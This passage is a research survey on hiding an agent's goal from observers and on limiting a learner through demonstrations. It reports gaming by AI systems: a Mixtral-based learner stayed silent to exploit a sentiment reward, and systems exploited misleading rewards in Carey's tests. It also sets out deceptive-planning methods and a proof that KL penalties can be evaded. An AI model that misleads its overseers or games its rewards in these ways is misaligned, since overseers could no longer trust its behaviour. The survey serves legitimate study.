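The order is visible in every row except the last, where the robot has stopped trying. By accepting a lower return, the firm only delays its discovery. An observer needs about 8 runs at a return of 2.5, and about 260 at 2.1, before the gap between the depot and the office is twice the sampling error. A landlord who watches a loading bay every day will see 260 runs within a year.

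In the paper's simulations, the researchers gave a standard algorithm ten recordings of a randomised agent, found the best policy for the reward the algorithm inferred, and scored that policy on the true reward. That policy often did almost as well as the true optimum, even when the agent's own minimum return was very low.

### Anti-rewards and a guaranteed minimum

Military theorists divide deception into hiding the truth and showing something false. Randomising only hides. Chirra and colleagues' own method, Max Misinformation, keeps the minimum return but uses the slack to do things that a well-informed agent would avoid:

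1. Find a near-optimal policy for the true reward, leaving every action with at least a small probability.
2. Give each action an anti-reward equal to minus the logarithm of that probability, so that the actions a good agent rarely takes score highest.
3. Among all policies whose true return is at least *E*<sub>min</sub>, choose the one with the most anti-reward.

In practice, the third step is to train on λ*r* + *r*<sup>−</sup>, where *r*<sup>−</sup> is the anti-reward, and adjust λ until the true return is at the minimum. The paper also tests anti-rewards that push the agent's whole occupancy measure away from the optimal one.

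The near-optimal policy visits the office, yard and depot with probabilities of roughly 0.01, 0.12 and 0.87, which gives anti-rewards of 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15. When the average reward must be at least 2.5, several policies tie for the highest average anti-reward. One goes to the office 25% of the time and the depot 75%, so an observer would conclude that the yard, which it never visits, is the worst of the three. Another splits its runs evenly between the yard and the depot, so an observer would conclude that these two are equally good. Both policies earn an average reward of 2.5, the same as the randomised policy that revealed the true ranking.

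The minimum also limits how well the robot can hide its favourite place. To average more than 2.5, it has to end more than half of its runs at the depot, because no other place is worth more than 2. A higher average requires even more runs to end there, which makes it harder for the robot to mislead anyone.

The table gives the average correlation between the true reward and the reward an observer recovered from the agent's complete behaviour. A lower correlation means the agent hid its reward better. For each task, the last column gives the range across the two or three anti-rewards that the researchers compared with randomising.

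| Simulated task | Randomising | Anti-rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated tasks | 0.98 | 0.43–0.77 |
| Frozen lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.17–0.46 |
| Frozen lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.14–0.26 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.05–0.18 |
| Four rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.05–0.11 |
| Switching network configurations for security | 0.09 | 0.22–0.46 |

Chirra and colleagues write that their method beat randomising in every environment, but randomising did better in the last row. The anti-reward method's advantage over noise is also slim. Against the same kind of observer, a noise-based method had correlations of 0.31, 0.09 and 0.11 on three tasks, while the best version of the anti-reward method had 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05. The other version tested did worse than noise on all three. The stronger argument for anti-rewards is that the user can choose the return in advance. With the noise method, return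 varied so widely between training runs that the user could not tell how much a given amount of noise would reduce it.

An observer who suspects deception could try to separate the agent's sincere behaviour from its misleading behaviour. The paper tests two such observers. Both group the places the agent visits into clusters and infer a reward from a single cluster. One picks the cluster at random, and the other picks the one where the agent spends the most time. Both did worse than an observer who treated all the behaviour as sincere. These strategies are fairly crude, and the researchers devised them to test their own method, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would fare against a determined opponent.

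As a side effect, the misleading routes are nearly fixed, so an observer can easily predict the agent's next move even without knowing its goal. Preparing several misleading policies and picking one at random before each run makes the moves harder to predict. Each policy meets the minimum return, so the mixture does too.

### Keeping several destinations plausible

A robot that makes a single trip has another option, which is to put off any action that would settle the question. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, assume that the observer has a list of candidate goals, one of them real. For each candidate *i*, the agent adds up how much value its actions so far would have wasted if *i* were the goal:

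$$\Delta_i = \sum_{(s,a)}\Bigl(Q_i(s,a) - \max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')\Bigr),\qquad P(i)\propto e^{\Delta_i}$$

A goal's total is zero if the path wastes nothing as a route to it, and negative otherwise. If the robot's path has wasted 1 unit as a route to the depot and 1 as a route to the yard, the two are equally probable. If it has wasted nothing as a route to the depot and 2 units as a route to the yard, the observer is 88% sure of the depot. At each step, the robot considers the actions that bring it closer to its real goal and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. Once the path has made a decoy implausible, the robot stops considering that decoy, because otherwise it would zigzag between destinations that no longer fool anyone.

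Liu and colleagues compared this ambiguity model with an honest agent and an "irrational" one, which is also rewarded for making poor progress towards every candidate goal. They scored each path by how far an observing algorithm placed the most probable false goal ahead of the true one, averaged over the path. The honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguous one −0.16, and two versions of the irrational one −0.13 and −0.009. The negative scores mean that the true goal was still ahead on average, though only just for the most irrational agent. That agent hid its goal best, but its paths were sometimes more than four times as long as the direct route.

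Liu and colleagues also tested the paths on 69 people recruited online, who knew that the agent might be trying to deceive them. Each person saw 38 paths, cut off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the journey, and estimated where the agent was going. After 25%, their guesses were close to random for all the agents, including the honest one. The researchers suspect that the warning led people to see deception in honest behaviour. The deceptive paths still misled people at 75%, by which point the algorithm had usually identified the destination, and they were more effective with five possible destinations than with three. With three destinations, people did slightly better on the ambiguous paths than on the honest ones at 75%, but the difference was less than three percentage points and the researchers attributed it to noise. The participants earned $4 each and had little reason to try hard, so people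 with money at stake might do better.

These methods hide the goal only until the robot arrives. Chirra and colleagues point out that an observer who sees many complete trips can easily identify the destination, because every trip ends there. A learner usually needs several complete recordings, so it can identify the destination in the same way.

### Reacting less to prices

Economists infer preferences by watching how people respond when prices change, so someone who wants to hide a goal knows which inference to block. Suppose a firm has 100 to spend each week on two kinds of supplies, and the value it gets is the number of units of A times the number of units of B. In the first week, A costs 1 per unit and B costs 2, and in the second week the prices are reversed. The firm does best by buying 50 of A and 25 of B in the first week, and 25 of A and 50 of B in the second. The second week's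 purchases would have cost 125 at the first week's prices.

Afriat's theorem, from 1967, turns such comparisons into a test. Write *p*<sub>k</sub> for the prices in week *k* and *x*<sub>k</sub> for the purchases. The purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function (the economist's version of a reward function) exactly when there are numbers *u*<sub>k</sub> and λ<sub>k</sub> > 0 such that, for every pair of weeks,

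$$u_s - u_k \ \le\ \lambda_k\, p_k\cdot(x_s - x_k)$$

In words, the purchases of week *s* can't have been better than those of week *k* by more than their extra cost was worth at the time. The more comfortably a utility function passes, the more confidence an observer can have in it. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, calls this slack the feasibility margin. To hide its utility *U*, an agent replaces its best responses *x*<sub>k</sub> with slightly worse ones, *y*<sub>k</sub>, that it can still afford:

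$$\min_{y}\ \sum_k \bigl[U(x_k)-U(y_k)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{margin}(y)\le(1-\eta)\,\text{margin}(x)$$

The masking coefficient η ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which puts the true utility at the threshold for failing the test. The agent gives up as little performance as it can for the chosen level of masking.

In the example, the firm could buy 40 of A and 30 of B in the first week and the reverse in the second. The second week's purchases would then have cost 110 at the first week's prices instead of 125, and the firm's value would fall from 1,250 to 1,200, or 4%. If it bought 33⅓ of each in both weeks, the difference in cost would disappear and the loss would be 11%. The firm hides its preferences by reacting less to prices, and the first reductions in its reaction lose the least value. Krishnamurthy applies this to a radar, treating a hostile drone's manoeuvres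 as the "prices", and reports that small sacrifices in the radar's performance can mask its utility significantly.

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea to hide a different secret, the radar's budget, meaning the limits on what it can do. The adversary already controls what the radar is trying to maximise and wants to learn this budget. The radar disguises its limits by deliberately overstepping or undershooting them a little. In a simulation of 100 encounters, stronger masking required larger departures from the real limits.

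Masking makes the true utility look like a poor guess without ruling it out. For any η below 1, an observer who keeps the whole feasible reward set, instead of picking the reward that fits by the widest margin, still has the true utility in that set. The masker also has to know which test the observer is using, and the optimisation is so hard that Krishnamurthy expects to find only a locally best disguise.

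### Observers who learn or interfere

Most of these methods assume an observer that doesn't learn from experience. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent make 400 trips across a grid with five possible destinations. The observer, a small neural network, predicted the destination from roughly the first half of each trip. It was then updated using the rest of the route and the true destination. Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model fooled the observer well at first, because the network had trained only on honest paths. But the model kept using much the same route, and by the last trips the observer recognised the destination early on.

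An agent that changed its route after every trip, based on the observer's last guess, also became worse at hiding its destination, because the observer had already changed its guesses by the time the agent adapted. The researchers' method makes the same adjustments, but after every second trip it also changes the policy they start from, based on how the observer's guesses have been shifting. This method kept the observer's belief in the true destination lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. When simulated pirates used the observer's guesses to intercept the agents, they caught every kind more often as the observer gained experience, but they caught the agent using this method least often.

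The agent in these experiments learned after each trip what the observer had guessed. A landlord is unlikely to share their guesses, so the firm would have to vary its disguise without knowing which parts had stopped working.

An observer may also act on what they believe. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer who can block one of several passages to make the agent's journey longer. Two older methods, one that heads for a decoy and one that keeps the destination ambiguous, performed poorly. In one grid they mostly took the shortest path and did not deceive the observer. In another they made detours past decoys that the observer could not block, which took extra time and had no effect. Suttle and colleagues' agent instead looks for paths that lead the observer to block the wrong passage.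 The benefit was largest when the intervention came during a short critical period, the first five steps in one grid and steps 19 to 30 in the other. Outside that period, the older methods sometimes did better.

The firm could apply this to its lease. The landlord can raise the rent on the depot but has no control over the yard, so it may not matter if the landlord learns what the yard is for. Disguising the firm's goal matters most just before the negotiations, when the landlord is deciding what to ask for.

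### When the learner is the one kept in the dark

These methods were built for an agent that knows its own goal and wants to hide it from a third party. Delegation fits this description as long as the third party is the landlord. The teacher demonstrates a disguised version of the job, and a behavioural clone copies the disguise along with the work, without distinguishing the two. The main drawback is that the clone can't adapt. It repeats the same disguise, so once the landlord learns to see through it, the teacher has to record a new one.

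When the robot belongs to the contractor, and the firm wants to keep the goal from the robot and from the engineers who can inspect it, the robot is now both the observer and the worker. The table shows what happens to two kinds of learner in the three-place example. The clone copies the proportions in the recordings, while the other infers a reward and then does whatever is best under it.

| Demonstration | Teacher earns | Clone earns | Goal-inferring learner earns |
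|---|---|---|---|
| Always the depot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Randomised (11.6%, 26.8%, 61.6%) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Half yard, half depot | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 or 3 |
| 60% yard, 40% depot | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2 |

A perfect clone gets the same reward per run as the teacher, so it loses just as much to the disguise, and it does so on every run. Copying errors can reduce a clone's reward further. If the disguise gives up 0.5 a run, a teacher who records 20 randomised runs loses 10 in total, while a robot that then makes 10,000 runs loses 5,000.

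The goal-inferring learner avoids the loss in the second row only because randomising fails to hide the goal. It works out that the depot is best and goes there every time. In the third row it can't tell whether the yard or the depot is the goal, and if it settles on the yard it earns less than the clone. In the last row the deception succeeds completely, and the learner confidently goes to the wrong place on every run. Chirra and colleagues measure privacy partly by the true return of a policy trained on the reward the observer infers. They count a low return as a success, but it is a failure for a firm that depends on the observer to do the job.

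The firm can't easily correct the robot afterwards. Telling it to ignore the trips to the yard would recover the lost value but also reveal that those trips were the disguise.

*Privacy-Preserving Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Privacy-Aware Learners* (Gohari, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows how a student can recover from a distorted lesson when it knows how much distortion to expect. A trained teacher shares its action probabilities with the student, but adds noise to protect its training data, which might include medical records. If the noisy probability that a robot should move is 0.75, and the noise is typically less than 0.09, the student treats anything from 0.66 to 0.84 as close enough and uses its own experience to decide within that range.

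These students learned about four times as fast as their teachers had and often ended up performing better, even though their networks were smaller. Students who copied the noisy answers blindly did significantly worse. But the successful students were also practising in the environment and collecting its rewards, so they knew what counted as doing well. The teacher was hiding only its training data, so letting them see the goal did no harm. A learner without the reward can't tell whether a trip to the yard is part of the job, a mistake or a disguise.

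The firm may not need to disguise its goal if the robot is a plain behavioural clone, which copies actions without inferring a goal. Distorting the demonstration then hides the goal only from people who study the recordings or watch the robot at work, and the firm has to decide whether that protection justifies making the robot perform worse.

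## Using demonstrations to limit what a learner may do

The firm could let the contractor set the robot's goal, such as delivering as many parcels as possible, instead of disguising the firm's own goal. The firm's demonstrations would then only limit how the robot pursues the contractor's goal, by showing what the firm accepts. The robot wouldn't need information about the firm's goal.

### Choosing what to permit

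Economists have studied arrangements like this since Bengt Holmström's 1984 work. A principal, such as a firm's owner, leaves a decision to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the circumstances but has different aims. The principal fixes a set of permitted actions, called the delegation set, and the agent chooses the one it prefers.

Suppose the robot decides each day how long to wait at the depot. The firm's ideal wait is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 10 hours, and it depends on deliveries that only the robot can see. The contractor charges by the hour, so the robot prefers to wait 2 hours longer than the firm's ideal. If the firm's loss is the squared difference between the actual wait and the ideal one, letting the robot choose freely gives an average daily loss of 4, and fixing the wait at 5 hours gives 8.3. The best upper limit is 8 hours, which gives an average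 daily loss of 2.9.

An observer who assumes the firm chose this limit well can work out that the longest wait the firm would ever want, minus the robot's bias, is 8 hours. But the longest wait could be 10 hours with a bias of 2, or 9 hours with a bias of 1, so the observer has to know the robot's preferences before they can deduce the firm's. The observer also can't tell from the limit why the firm wants anyone at the depot.

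*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know how likely each circumstance is and plans for the worst case. Suppose the agent always wants a higher action than the principal does. If the agent's lowest ideal is at least as high as the principal's highest, the principal should fix a single action, halfway between the principal's lowest and highest ideals. A fixed wait of 5 hours would suit a firm whose ideal ranges from 0 to 10 hours and one whose ideal ranges from 4 to 6, so an observer learns only the midpoint. When the agent's and principal's ranges overlap, the best rule can let the agent take its ideal action where the disagreement is small, and it uses lotteries over actions to restrain the agent elsewhere. The terms of these lotteries depend on the principal's ideals across many circumstances, so an observer can learn much more from this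 rule.

A principal can easily write down a limit on waiting times, but not a list of every movement a robot may make in a building. The principal can instead use demonstrations to define which movements are permitted.

### Building a permitted set from safe demonstrations

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use recordings of several teachers who obey the same constraints but have different goals. For example, drivers at a crossroads may want to turn left or right, but they all have to keep their distance from other cars. The learner is told neither the goals nor the constraints. The method, CoCoRL, assumes that every teacher obeyed the constraints and that the constraints depend on a known list of features.

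Each constraint *j* limits a weighted sum of the policy's feature expectations *F*(π), the discounted feature totals that feature matching also uses:

$$w_j\cdot F(\pi)\le \xi_j$$

The weights *w*<sub>j</sub> set how much each feature counts towards the constraint, and ξ<sub>j</sub> is the maximum. The learner knows neither, nor how many constraints there are. CoCoRL works in three steps:

1. Average each teacher's feature totals over their recordings, which gives one point *F*(π<sub>i</sub>) per teacher.
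2. Form the convex hull of these points, which contains every weighted average of them:

$$\mathcal{S}=\Bigl\{\pi : F(\pi)=\sum_i \lambda_i F(\pi_i),\ \ \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Bigr\}$$

3. Turn the sides of the hull into constraints, and use reinforcement learning to find the policy inside them that earns the most under the new reward.

Every policy in the hull is safe because an average of numbers that are all below a limit is also below it. For any constraint,

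$$w_j\cdot F(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\, w_j\cdot F(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j$$

The proof doesn't mention the teachers' goals, and it works even if the teachers pursued them badly.

Suppose a building limits how long a robot may block a lift and a corridor. One teacher's route has expected blocking times of 2 minutes for the lift and 0 for the corridor, or (2, 0), and another's has (0, 2). A robot that picks one of the two routes by coin toss before each run has expected blocking times of (1, 1), so the demonstrations show that (1, 1) is safe. They don't show that (2, 2) is safe, because both teachers' behaviour fits two different rules. If the building allows 2 minutes for each, (2, 2) is fine, but if it allows 2 minutes in total, (2, 2) breaks the rule.

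| Expected costs | With (2, 0) and (0, 2) | With (0, 0) as well |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Certified | Certified |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Not certified | Certified |
| (2, 2) | Not certified | Not certified |

CoCoRL doesn't certify the behavior in the middle row, even though blocking things less seems safer, because the method doesn't assume that less of a feature is better. Two demonstrations certify only the line between them. A third demonstration, in which the robot stays out of everyone's way, extends the certified set to a triangle.

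The guarantee applies to average costs. A robot that blocks both the lift and the corridor for 2 minutes on half of its runs, and does nothing on the other half, also has expected costs of (1, 1), so CoCoRL would permit it. If the real rule is never to block both on the same run, the teachers obeyed it, but the two averages don't show this. For CoCoRL to enforce the rule, someone would have to think of it and add a feature for it.

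### Why the permitted set can't safely be larger

Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the hull of the demonstrations is certain to be safe. The sides of the hull could be the real constraints. In that case, every teacher would have obeyed them, and any policy outside the hull would break at least one.

If the teachers did as well as the constraints allowed, the recordings can also show that some behaviour is forbidden. Suppose one teacher blocks the lift for 2 minutes on average and another for 6. If each has a goal that depends linearly on this number, and neither is indifferent to it, the first must prefer lower numbers and the second higher ones. Any average below 2 or above 6 must therefore break a constraint, because otherwise one of them would have chosen it. With more features, the recordings usually also leave a region where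 it is unclear whether behaviour is allowed, such as (2, 2) in the earlier example.

The hull's shape can reveal information about the teachers. With one teacher, the hull is a single point, so the learner has to match that teacher's feature totals exactly, as in feature matching. With a few teachers, its corners still show what each of them did. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the teachers are optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and their goals vary in the same way as the learner's future tasks, the hull eventually contains the best permitted policy for those tasks. But once the hull fills the whole set that the constraints allow, it looks the same whoever the teachers were. A firm could therefore keep its goal private by mixing its recordings with those of other firms in the building. If none of the firms ever uses the yard, however, the yard stays off limits even if it is safe.

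### Why an inferred reward doesn't replace a constraint

Lindner and colleagues show why a reward inferred from demonstrations can fail to include the constraints. Suppose the robot may use each of two lifts for at most half of its trips, so it has to split them evenly. A reward that explains an even split must value the lifts equally, but under that reward it is just as good to use one lift every time, which breaks the rule.

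Adding the same penalty to each teacher's own reward doesn't solve the problem. For example, one teacher might like both lifts equally while another prefers the second. The rule makes both split their trips evenly, but no single penalty can make an even split the best choice for both.

The researchers compared the approaches on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal squares and 10 squares with limits on how often the agent could visit them. CoCoRL's policies were always safe and approached the best safe ones as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies, not even one that had the teachers' true rewards. A simpler method, which replayed whichever recorded policy scored best on the new task, matched CoCoRL until the researchers changed how the grid responded to moves. The replayed policies then produced different feature totals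 and became unsafe, whereas CoCoRL planned a new policy whose totals stayed inside the hull.

Another experiment used a driving simulator with a four-way crossroads and computer-generated drivers as teachers. CoCoRL learned constraints from left and right turns and then applied them to driving straight on. In another test, it learned among very defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. It stayed safe throughout, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to score well. When the planner couldn't find a policy inside a small hull, the car stood still before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. The inverse reinforcement learning methods usually avoided crashes, since crashing also reduced their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances that got in the way of the goal.

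### Inferring constraints when the goal is known

Most other methods need the teacher's reward to work out what the teacher chose not to do. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that if a teacher is optimal, any way of doing the task that would earn a higher reward must be forbidden. Suppose a teacher wants the shortest route but walks 14 metres instead of taking a direct 10-metre path across squares A, B and C. At least one of those squares must be forbidden. If another demonstration crosses A and B, the forbidden square must be C. The method samples many higher-reward paths that obey the known laws of motion, then looks for a set of forbidden squares that blocks all of them without blocking any demonstration.

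This inference fails if the learner doesn't know the goal, because the teacher might have taken the longer route for something along the way. Chou and colleagues therefore assume a known cost function. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also assumes a known reward, and describes a procedure that alternates between two steps. One step trains a policy to earn the reward within the current constraint, and the other adjusts the constraint to separate the situations this policy visits from those the expert visits. If there are several tasks, the constraint has to fit all of them.

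Many methods of this second kind let the learner explore, and it may break the rules it is trying to learn. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by using only safe recordings. They first fit a model of how the system moves. If a small change to the teacher's path would have raised the reward and the teacher didn't make it, a constraint probably ruled it out. The method uses the model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned a higher reward, and trains a network to treat that behaviour as forbidden. In simulated robot control tasks, it recovered constraints better and led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that also used fixed recordings. The main version must still be given the teacher's reward.

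*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement by inferring the goals and the constraints together. Its method sorts unlabelled recordings into groups and estimates what each group prefers. It then checks each grid square that nobody visited, and marks the square as forbidden if ruling it out makes the recorded paths noticeably more probable. The test used a six-by-six grid, with ten paths from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The method correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but also marked some ordinary squares that neither expert had a reason to cross.

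| Method | Teacher's goal | Places no teacher went |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Known | Forbidden if they explain why the teacher rejected a cheaper path |
| Zhang and colleagues | Known in the main version | Probably forbidden if going there would have earned more |
| Shah and colleagues | Inferred | Forbidden if ruling them out makes the recordings more probable |
| Lindner and colleagues | Not needed | Outside the permitted set unless the feature totals stay in the hull |

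Inferring the goals and constraints together is the least attractive option for a firm with a private goal, because it produces an estimate of that goal. CoCoRL does not produce one, but anyone who has the recordings can still apply inverse reinforcement learning to them to estimate the goal.

### Quantilizers

A demonstration can also set a softer limit, which allows unusual behaviour but keeps it rare. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer. It ranks the actions people might take by how well they serve the learner's goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, weighted by how often people take each. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a system that maximises its goal.

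If *D*(*a*) is the probability that a demonstrator takes action *a*, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *C* that is never negative, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[C]$$

Suppose the firm has recorded 100 runs, one of which did damage worth 1,000 that the robot's goal doesn't count. A robot that copies a run at random causes damage of 10 per run on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the ten runs that delivered the most parcels. If the damaging run is among them, the average rises tenfold, to 100, but can't go higher. A robot that always repeats the run with the most parcels might cause damage of 1,000 every time.

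The firm doesn't have to say what the damage was or why it matters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this explicit by splitting the designer's real objective into a stated reward *U* and an unstated one, *I*. The demonstrations have to respect the unstated part well enough that its average is no worse than −*k*. If the unstated part can only subtract from the total, a quantilizer's real performance is at least

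$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

and with a suitable *q* no other strategy has a better guarantee. But if the unstated part can also add an unlimited amount, a quantilizer can lose much more, because it may drop something valuable that the demonstrators usually did. Either copying the demonstrations or maximising the stated reward then has the better guarantee, depending on how bad the unstated part can get. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying has a guarantee.

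Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. A car that should have crossed a finishing line earned reward for moving right, a one-legged robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that maximised these rewards exploited them and did badly at the real tasks, and quantilizers did better on all three. Quantilizers clearly beat plain copying only with the robot, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than copying with the car and the pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the results give the theory limited support. The guarantee also doesn't allow for the errors introduced by learning from samples of behaviour, as these systems had to.

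The bound also becomes weaker if the learner quantilizes every step separately. With *q* = 0.5, each step can double the probability of an action, so a particular sequence of ten actions could become 1,024 times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses decisions over many steps and shows that a computer can find a quantilal policy in polynomial time, so the task isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

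### Penalties for departing from a model of the demonstrator

Language-model training commonly uses another soft limit, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a learner's policy π and a base policy β, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

The learner's divergence from the base policy is large when the learner often does things that are rare under the base policy, and infinite if it does anything the base policy never does. Making a one-in-a-hundred outcome certain gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 never diverges from its base policy by more than log 10, or 2.3.

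The penalty works well if β is the demonstrator's real policy, but in practice β is a model trained on recordings. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this makes the limit unreliable. Training makes the model cover what the demonstrator does, but it doesn't rule out everything the demonstrator wouldn't do. Suppose the demonstrator would never send the robot into the yard. The recordings can't prove this, so a model trained on them might reasonably give the yard a probability of 1%. A learner that goes there every time would then get a penalty of 4.6, whereas the penalty measured against the demonstrator's real policy would be infinite.

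A better model doesn't necessarily fix this, as Cohen and colleagues prove for an idealised one that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator and gives shorter explanations more weight. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Take any explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour, and any event that has never happened, such as the first fire alarm on a Sunday.
2. Construct a twin of this explanation. It predicts the same behaviour until the event happens, and after that it predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the learner's reward almost perfectly.
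3. The recordings can't count against the twin, because the event isn't in them. The twin loses weight only for being longer, by the amount of code it takes to describe the event, the reward and the switch.
4. The learner can therefore wait for the event and then behave as the twin predicts. The total penalty depends on the length of that extra code, however long the learner continues.

If the extra code takes 20 bits, the twin keeps at least about a millionth of the original explanation's weight, and the learner's total penalty is at most about 14. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They assume that the reward is imperfect, so that scoring almost perfectly on it would be dangerous. No computer can run the idealised model, so the proof is a warning about very careful predictors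 rather than a description of existing ones.

The researchers tested part of the argument by training a learner based on the language model Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher in conversations with a student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over a whole conversation. Training led the learner to stay silent, because the student then often did too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, while the learner was establishing the silence, and continuing it added almost none. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the learner's 85% of the time under the tighter limit and 89% under the looser one.

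Under a limit of 10, a learner can make an outcome certain if the model gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the learner's behavior probably differed more from real people's than from the model's. The experiment showed that even a small limit can let a learner switch to a simple habit that its demonstrators didn't have. It didn't confirm every step of the theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

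One proposed remedy is a more cautious model that keeps every explanation of the demonstrator's behavior that is still plausible. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that the learner requests the demonstrator's help.

| Explanation | Depot | Office | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
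| C | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Cautious model | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0 |

The cautious model's probabilities add up to 0.88, so it asks for help 12% of the time. The penalty for entering the yard is now infinite. As long as the model keeps the true explanation among its candidates, this penalty is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator's real policy. The model needs help less often over time. But its advantages remain theoretical because nobody has found a practical way to build such a model for a large system.

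### Handing risky choices back

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) makes asking for help an action the learner can choose. This is meant to avoid traps, which are mistakes the learner can never undo. Suppose one of two ramps leads to a pit and a robot doesn't know which. It can't learn by trial and error, because a wrong choice ends the job. But it can let an adviser choose and watch. If the adviser takes the left ramp, the robot can rule out a pit on the left and take that ramp itself from then on.

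The adviser must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. The adviser doesn't have to be good at the job otherwise. The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it.
2. Pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by current belief, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
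3. Before each action, check it against all the remaining hypotheses. If the adviser would never take it under one of them, let the adviser act instead.
4. Update the beliefs after every step, and discard hypotheses that have become too improbable.

If rewards matter over a period 16 times as long, Kosoy's bound on the total loss becomes 8 times as large and the bound on the number of questions doubles. The bound on the average loss per step therefore halves, and the bound on how often the robot asks for help falls to an eighth. Because the robot plans for its own reward, it can do better than the adviser.

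Some such assumptions are unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general a learner either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It also shows that the learner can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a family that would be learnable if there were no risk of catastrophe.

Kosoy's result covers environments with finitely many situations, so a robot with enough time could ask about all of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to infinitely many situations by letting the learner apply an answer to similar situations and ask only about unfamiliar ones. The learner's average performance approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer, but it isn't guaranteed to outperform a mediocre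 mentor. Progress can also be very slow. Halving the bound on the average loss takes 16 times as long when each situation is described by one number, and about 4 million times as long when it is described by ten.

An adviser can help a firm keep its goal private because the adviser never has to explain its answers. The robot learns that the left ramp is safe without being told what is at the bottom of the right one. But as with DAgger, the adviser's answers may reveal more about the goal than ordinary recordings would.

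## What is lost when the reasons are left out

A robot that watches an adviser take the left ramp can learn that this ramp is safe, but not why, so it has to guess in another building. Several rules usually fit everything a teacher has shown, and they can call for different actions in situations the teacher never showed. A learner with the wrong rule can therefore fail at the first unfamiliar step. This differs from compounding error, in which a learner with roughly the right rule makes small errors that add up.

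### Copying the wrong cue

A learner that copies demonstrations can do worse because it has more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network can predict braking from the light alone, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. The second network has to use the road, and it drives well.

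Testing a clone on held-back recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking go together in those recordings too.

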